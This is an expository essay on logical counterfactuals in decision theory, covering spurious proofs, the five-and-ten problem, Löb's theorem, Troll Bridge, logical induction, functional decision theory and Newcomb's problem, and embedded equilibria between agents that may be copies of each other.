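A proof search can also give a wrong answer about a very simple program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and the program A() being evaluated always returns Low. Arithmetic easily proves that A() is not Med, so by the principle of explosion it also proves "A() = Med → E() = 3", where E() is the outcome. If the search tries Med before High, it reports Med as the best action available to the program, although High is better.

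An agent that runs the search on its own code avoids this failure. Suppose arithmetic proved that the agent does not take some action a. By explosion, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The search starts with that outcome, so it would return either a or an action it tried earlier that also provably leads to the best outcome. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent can't return a, because that would contradict the proof. If it returned the other action, it would actually get the best outcome. So the agent either gets the best outcome or has no provably untaken actions to which explosion could apply.

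### The five-and-ten problem

The agent avoids being misled by spurious proofs only because it searches for the best outcome first. A spurious proof can then only make an untaken action look excellent, which gives the agent a reason to take it. An agent that compares actions could instead find a proof that an action is bad, avoid the action, and so make the proof's conclusion true.

Demski and Garrabrant show this with the earlier choice between two banknotes, known as the five-and-ten problem. The universe program U() returns 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

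(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)

The agent takes the five if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though this rule looks safe because taking the five is never better.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". In symbols, the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

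Arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself.

Now let P be "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument runs:

1. Suppose P is provable. With a long enough search, the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the five.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of P is true as well, since a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.
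4. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 used only the code of the two programs, so arithmetic can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while the agent's search is limited. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited resources.

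Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no error, and P is true. But "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, so it is no reason to refuse the ten. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent's choice keeps the conditional true.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) credits Fallenstein with first seeing the danger of spurious proofs for UDT. Slepnev built an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and takes whatever action the proof shows to be best. Someone who wants the agent to choose badly can give it a spurious proof, which will pass the check because it is valid.

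### Attempted repairs

The agent above takes the ten only by default. We could instead have it accept the shortest proof about its actions, but whether this works depends on how the universe program is written. With a universe this simple, the straightforward proof that ten dollars is worth ten dollars is very short, and the agent chooses correctly. Demski and Garrabrant note that rewriting the program in a more complicated but equivalent form lengthens the straightforward proof but hardly lengthens the spurious one.

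A better repair is to have the agent "play chicken". Before doing anything else, it looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. The universe's code implies that if A() = 10 then U() = 10, while P implies that if A() = 10 then U() = 0, so together they prove that A() is not 10. An agent that could prove P could therefore, with a little more searching, prove that it won't take the ten. It would then immediately take it, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, P has no proof, and the agent can find the straightforward proof instead.

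If arithmetic is sound, the agent never has to carry out this perverse-looking rule, which tells it to take an action just because it has proved that it won't. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) showed that for simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour.

Adding uncertainty helps less. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof about the 95% case. As the earlier cosmic ray example showed, uncertainty can also give an untaken action a well-defined value that isn't sensible.

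The agent could also occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. Researchers call this epsilon-exploration, after the small probability ε of trying something different. It works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore, since otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about the others. Given enough similar choices, the agent would learn that ten dollars is worth more than five.

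But an action can have different effects when it is rare and unexpected than when it is habitual. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might turn out well because the interviewer doesn't predict it, or because a one-off theft goes unpunished. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that habitually steals. If the agent explores by occasionally stealing at random, it learns the value of a one-off theft rather than the value of habitual stealing, which it needs to know.

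### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a harder test because the repairs work against the agent. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and going through the stream instead is worth 0. If the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. Arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, so the bridge is safe.

Suppose the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is worth 10. Let Q be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Then:

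1. Suppose that Q is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is worth 10. So arithmetic proves that crossing is worth 10 and also that it is worth −10.
3. Arithmetic can also prove that the agent crosses, by following its code. So arithmetic is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true, and arithmetic can prove this.
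5. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable. The agent proves that crossing would be a disaster, and takes the stream.

The agent's choice to stay off the bridge is understandable. Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so this agent could never have proved that the bridge was safe. But the agent becomes certain that the bridge would explode, when at most it should be unsure. Sam Eisenstat found the underlying result. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a purely mathematical version and concludes that a provable implication of this kind is not a real counterfactual consequence.

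An agent that uses probabilities makes a plain mistake. Suppose it plays chicken by crossing whenever it gives crossing a probability of zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that crossing is worth −10 and crosses anyway, it can't have crossed for the expected utility. It must have crossed because of the rule, so the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing is worth −10. The agent stays off the bridge even if we shrink the loss to a millionth of a unit, because it is certain of the loss rather than weighing a small risk against a large gain.

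Random exploration fails in the same way if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore. An agent that learns only by trial and error, and never looks for proofs, can do better. If it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it keeps crossing safely.

The agent's reasoning can be defended, but it gets the order of deliberation wrong. The defense is that if the agent crossed, it would have to have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it would be right to expect an explosion. But a chess player who wants to know what a move would lead to has to work out the replies to it. If she began with "I would have to be mad to play that, so I would lose", she could reject a brilliant move without looking at it. Troll Bridge is contrived, and it would be a poor reason to worry about any particular machine. Still, it seems a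 fair test of whether a theory gives the right counterfactuals, and the agents that play chicken fail it.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

All these agents treat whatever they can prove as settled, so they might seem to need a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplies one, with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all statements of arithmetic and revises them as a slow theorem-prover delivers results. The algorithm treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The paper's criterion is, roughly, that no trading strategy that a computer can work out efficiently can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

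As a result, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given one is a 7. It also learns to predict the outputs of long computations before they finish, and to estimate its own probabilities accurately without falling into paradox. An agent built on it could be unsure of its own output while it deliberates, so it could give "A() = 5" a probability above zero and calculate the expected utility of taking the five.

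That defines the value of an untaken action, but the value may be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues use Fermat's last theorem as an example. In 1993, before the theorem was proved, mathematicians would have said that its falsity implied the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves, whereas after the proof its falsity formally implied that 1 = 2. An algorithm that stays unsure about the theorem for a long time will probably have sensible conditional beliefs in the meantime, but they could not guarantee this. As the probability that the theorem is false goes to zero, the conditional probabilities "are not guaranteed to be reasonable".

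The market analogy suggests why. The probability of B given A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A. If A turns out to be false, both shares become worthless, whether or not it was reasonable to expect B from A, so traders who priced the connection well earn no more in the end than those who priced it badly. When an agent compares its options, A is "the agent takes this action", which is false for every action except one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, still lists the quality of these beliefs as unclear.

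Later work has nonetheless kept using probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents would preserve their own decision procedures over time. It uses several versions of UDT that maximize expected utility, because Löb's theorem had obstructed the same project for agents that rely on proof.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't solve the troll bridge problem either. An agent that uses logical induction, explores occasionally, and faces the bridge repeatedly may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each ordinary crossing. Eventually it discovers the Löbian proof, becomes convinced that the next crossing would be a disaster, and stops. An agent whose beliefs followed proofs less closely might never be convinced and would keep crossing, but then improving its logic would make its decisions worse.

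## Can decision theory avoid logical counterfactuals, or borrow an account of them?

Functional decision theory (FDT) turns the graph with a node for the algorithm into a general rule for choosing. An agent that follows it asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) test the rule on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time predicts its choice and leaves. She puts the million in the opaque box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

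| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gives $1,000 more whatever that box contains. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning, so an agent that follows CDT usually leaves with $1,000.

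FDT keeps Pearl's method of setting a variable by hand but applies it to the decision function instead of the physical act. Let F be the function's output, and let s range over the states of the world, here a full box and an empty one. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a formula that amounts to this:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(F = a)) × U(a, s)

The expression do(F = a) means setting F to a by intervention. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to both the agent's act and the prediction, because the predictor relied on an accurate model of the agent. Setting F to "one box" makes the opaque box full with probability 0.99, for an expected payoff of $990,000. Setting F to "both boxes" makes it full with probability 0.01, for an expected payoff of $10,000 plus the visible $1,000, so the FDT agent takes one box.

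EDT gives the same figures here, but it differs from FDT when a correlation doesn't come from the agent's decision function. If smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. FDT allows it because the function's output doesn't affect who has the lesion.

Some philosophers reject FDT's verdicts. If both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, FDT still requires it to leave the $1,000 behind, which Schwarz calls insane in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Even those who like the verdicts face another problem. FDT's formula needs a graph that includes logical dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has one. They call inferring such dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. Levinstein and Soares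 also concede that nobody has a full theory of logical counterfactuals, or of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together.

### Two readings of "my decision algorithm"

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that FDT can often do without counterpossibles, because "if my decision algorithm returned 'one box'" is ambiguous between a possible and an impossible reading. Similarly, in a lottery where the winning number was 7, "if the winning number had been even" describes a different, possible draw, but "if 7 had been even" describes something impossible.

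On the flexible reading, "my decision algorithm" means whichever algorithm I would be using. I could have used one that takes one box, so the antecedent is possible and the ordinary theory of counterfactuals applies. A good predictor would have noticed the difference, so the million would probably be there. On the fixed reading, the phrase names the function I actually use. If that function returns "both boxes", it does so in every possible world, so the antecedent is impossible.

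Most people don't know which function describes their decisions. Kocurek argues that their calculations should reflect this uncertainty, which requires the flexible reading. The fixed reading matters only for an agent that meets a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let D be whichever algorithm the agent uses, and let d be the function it actually uses. The condition requires the agent to be certain that D is d, both when it supposes that D returns some output and when it supposes that d returns that output. Each supposition then makes the other certain, so under modest further assumptions each proposition is as probable under one supposition as under the other, and switching to the flexible reading no longer avoids the impossibility.

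Kocurek thinks a few people might meet this condition, perhaps after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, but that a program with access to its own source code is a likelier case. The condition is demanding even for such a program. It can learn from its code what it runs, but not what it would have run if its output had been different. It can know that it runs d and still suppose that its programmers had written something else. Schwarz had already complained that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they hold fixed, under every supposition, the agent's knowledge that it follows FDT.

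Counterfactual Robustness also conflicts with Strangeness of Impossibility, the condition that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. Kocurek mentions the conflict in a footnote. We can derive it from a principle that Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, pair with that condition: whatever is necessary would still be true if something possible were the case. Suppose that d returns "both boxes". Then:

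1. It is possible that D returns "one box", since the agent could have used another algorithm.
2. It is necessary that d returns "both boxes", since this is a mathematical fact.
3. So if D returned "one box", d would still return "both boxes".
4. So if D returned "one box", the agent would not be using d.

Counterfactual Robustness requires the agent to be certain that some impossible world where its code gives a different output is closer than any possible world where it has different code. This conflicts with Strangeness of Impossibility, the principle that every possible world is closer than any impossible one, which non-vacuists relied on to preserve ordinary logic for possible antecedents. So although "My algorithm returns 'one box'" is possible on the flexible reading, this agent can't count on ordinary logic when it works out what would follow.

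### Would a different algorithm do?

Kocurek points out that the flexible reading gives FDT's advocates the verdicts they want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking case. Schwarz similarly suggests that the agent could suppose it is the kind of agent who takes one box. But Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly say that the agent asks what would happen if its own process reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if it used a different process.

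The two questions can have different answers. Suppose two companies independently write the same program, and the two copies meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one company had written a different program, the other's would not have changed, so the flexible reading gives neither copy a reason to cooperate. That reading therefore doesn't give Yudkowsky and Soares everything they want, because they hold that the two moves depend on each other since both machines compute the same function, however the programs came to be written.

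The flexible reading does avoid an awkward result. In a case of Schwarz's, someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but would rather be miserable than not exist. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably never have been born, so FDT tells them to have children. On the flexible reading, unless they got their algorithm from their father, they can suppose that theirs was different while his stayed the same, and so remain childless.

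One proposal for artificial agents develops the flexible reading by letting source code vary with the agent's policy, its complete plan for what to do after any series of observations. When a program that has read its code, A, considers an action A wouldn't take, it supposes that it had different code, B, and read that instead. This involves no impossible world. It also removes the usual source of spurious proofs, since a proof that A never takes the ten-dollar bill doesn't show what an agent running B would get by taking it.

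But many programs could stand in for A, and the programmers' reason for writing a different one may matter. Suppose a program has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. The most likely world in which its programmers built a program that goes right might be one where going right yields 100. The original program could then go right because of a payoff that exists only in that other world. A defender can answer that the fixed reading is stranger still, because it requires imagining that the same payoff-maximizing code prefers 5 to 10. Another option is to change A as little as possible, by adding a single exception for the present choice. But an environment like Troll Bridge could penalize programs that contain such exceptions.

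A more radical way to avoid logical counterfactuals is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Until a program has worked out its own output, it can't rule out any output, and it can compare the material conditionals it can establish. The proof search in UDT works this way. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is perfect and has a copy of the program. Before the program has worked out its choice, it can establish that if it takes one box it gets $1,000,000, and that if it takes both it gets $1,000, so it takes one.

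Once a program has proved that it takes one box, it can prove every conditional that begins "if I take both boxes", including the one that ends "I get a billion dollars". So the conditionals are useful only until someone works out the choice. An observer with a faster computer who already knows the choice can't use them to judge whether it was a good one. A program that proves too early what it will do is also vulnerable to spurious proofs, and the usual protection, playing chicken, fails in the Troll Bridge problem.

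### Can the agent have probabilities under an impossible supposition?

An agent that keeps the fixed reading has to assign probabilities while supposing that d returns something it does not return. Schwarz doubts that the results would be probabilities at all. The agent should presumably stay certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because it can't conclude anything if it is unsure whether 0 equals 1. But those axioms entail that d returns "both boxes", while the agent is supposing that d returns "one box". In standard probability theory, whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so the agent would have to be certain of both outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT satisfies a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected-utility maximization from more basic conditions on preference and belief, but the theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under a supposition.

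Kocurek gives a simpler version of the problem. If we suppose "A and not A", its probability is 1. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so A and "not A" both have probability 1. But the axioms also require that P(not A) = 1 − P(A) = 0.

His reply is that "not" has two meanings. Intuitionists are logicians who do not accept "A or not A" as a general law, so an intuitionist may give it a probability below 1. A theorist describing her beliefs can still use a classical "not", for which the law always holds. Below, NOT is the theorist's word and "not" is the agent's. Under the contradictory supposition, P(A and not A) = 1, but P(A and NOT A) = 0. The probability axioms apply to NOT. They require P(NOT A) to be 0, which it is, but they don't limit P(not A) in this way.

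The same reply can handle Schwarz's arithmetical case if the agent's mathematical words can change meaning too. The reply shows that an impossible supposition need not make the probabilities incoherent, but coherence is a weak requirement. An agent could coherently be certain that the opaque box would be full if d returned "one box", or certain that it would be empty, so it needs something more than coherence to determine which is right.

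### What would tell the agent which dependencies hold?

Philosophers have several accounts of counterpossibles that an agent might borrow. Suppose d returns "both boxes", so the opaque box is probably empty, and the agent wants to know what the box would contain if d returned "one box".

If the agent ranks impossible worlds by closeness, it has to compare at least two in which d returns "one box". In one, the box is still empty, but the predictor is wrong. In the other, the box is full, so the predictor is right but the contents of the box have changed. A ranking that puts particular facts first supports taking both boxes, and a ranking that puts the predictor's reliability first supports taking one. The account allows either ranking, so the agent would need some other reason to choose between them.

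Causal models with nodes for mathematical facts express the choice more clearly. An arrow from d's output to the prediction means that the box would probably be full. Setting the node by hand also cuts it off from the axioms that fix its actual value, so the contradiction doesn't spread. But it is hard to know where to draw the arrows. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no counterpart for logical ones. An experimenter can switch a machine on and off to see what changes, but can't make 123 × 456 come out differently. Schwarz adds that the modeller must also decide whether the agent's outputs in other problems change along with its output in Newcomb's problem. If they do, the agent might choose an act only because a different act would have good results in a different problem.

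Kocurek and Jerzak explain counterpossibles about logic by changes in the meanings of words. Their example uses the Liar sentence, which says of itself that it is not true. The conditional "If the Liar were both true and not true, the moon would be made of green cheese" sounds false. But it is hard to deny once we add to the antecedent that "and" and "not" have their classical meanings, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. They conclude that the original conditional sounds false only because we let those words change meaning, which makes the antecedent coherent. They think the conditional is vacuously true without such a change. They also suggest extending this treatment to other counterpossibles.

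Kocurek applies the idea to agents. The agent considers pairs of an interpretation of its words and a possible world, keeps the pairs in which the antecedent is true, and checks whether the consequent is true in them too. "d returns 'one box'" is true if "d" names a different function that does return "one box". We can pair this interpretation with the actual world, where the machine still takes both boxes and the opaque box is still empty, or with a world where the machine runs that other function and the box is probably full. Kocurek says that only reasonable interpretations count and that context determines which are reasonable, and he admits that part of the problem remains. In this example, the change of meaning makes the antecedent true, but the choice of world determines what is in the box.

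He also suggests that artificial agents could learn which rankings or graphs earn the most utility in typical situations. This seems to be his most practical suggestion. In repeated Newcomb problems, agents whose graphs had an arrow from the algorithm to the prediction would end up richer. But the trials would compare agents that run different algorithms, which is the comparison relevant to the flexible reading, and would not show what would happen if one algorithm had a different output.

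### Supplying the dependencies by hand

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, make the dependencies an explicit input. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else and reason much like EDT agents. As in EDT, therefore, conditioning on an action that an agent is certain not to take means dividing zero by zero.

To fill the gap, Meulemans and colleagues add a distribution q over the ways in which the agents' policies might be related. Let v be the true distribution over what the agents do. They mix the two as (1 − ε)v + εq and let ε shrink to zero. If the agent never defects under v, only q contributes to the probability of defecting. The probability that the other agent defects, given that this one does, is then:

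ε × q(both defect) / (ε × q(this agent defects))

The ε cancels and leaves the conditional probability given by q. The agent uses v where v already defines a conditional probability. A set of policies is an embedded equilibrium if each agent's policy is the best response according to these probabilities and q allows for what the agents actually do.

Suppose both agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are certain to cooperate, so each gets 2. Let c be the probability, according to q, that the other agent would still cooperate if this one defected. Defecting is worth 3c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 2c, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if c is at most 1/2. Meulemans and colleagues point out that classical game theory also makes an assumption here. It holds the other player's policy fixed, which makes c equal to 1 and rules out cooperation.

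The result therefore depends on q, which the definition takes as given. Meulemans and colleagues say that the relations between policies might come from nature, as with genetic kinship, or from a designer, as when a program plays against itself. They also argue that an agent that favours simple hypotheses should take the possibility of copies seriously, because a world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

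An agent's initial probability that the other is a copy can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, two identical agents play the dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a range of policies. They cooperate once each thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose that half of the independent draws would always defect against a defector. Then the agents eventually cooperate only if α is above 1/3. If α is 0.4, they defect at first and later cooperate for good. If it is 0.3, they defect forever, even though they are still identical.

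Simplicity gives an agent some reason to expect copies of itself, but it doesn't settle how a rough imitation would respond to an action the agent is certain not to take. Experience can't correct a mistake about this, because the agent never takes the action and so never sees the response.
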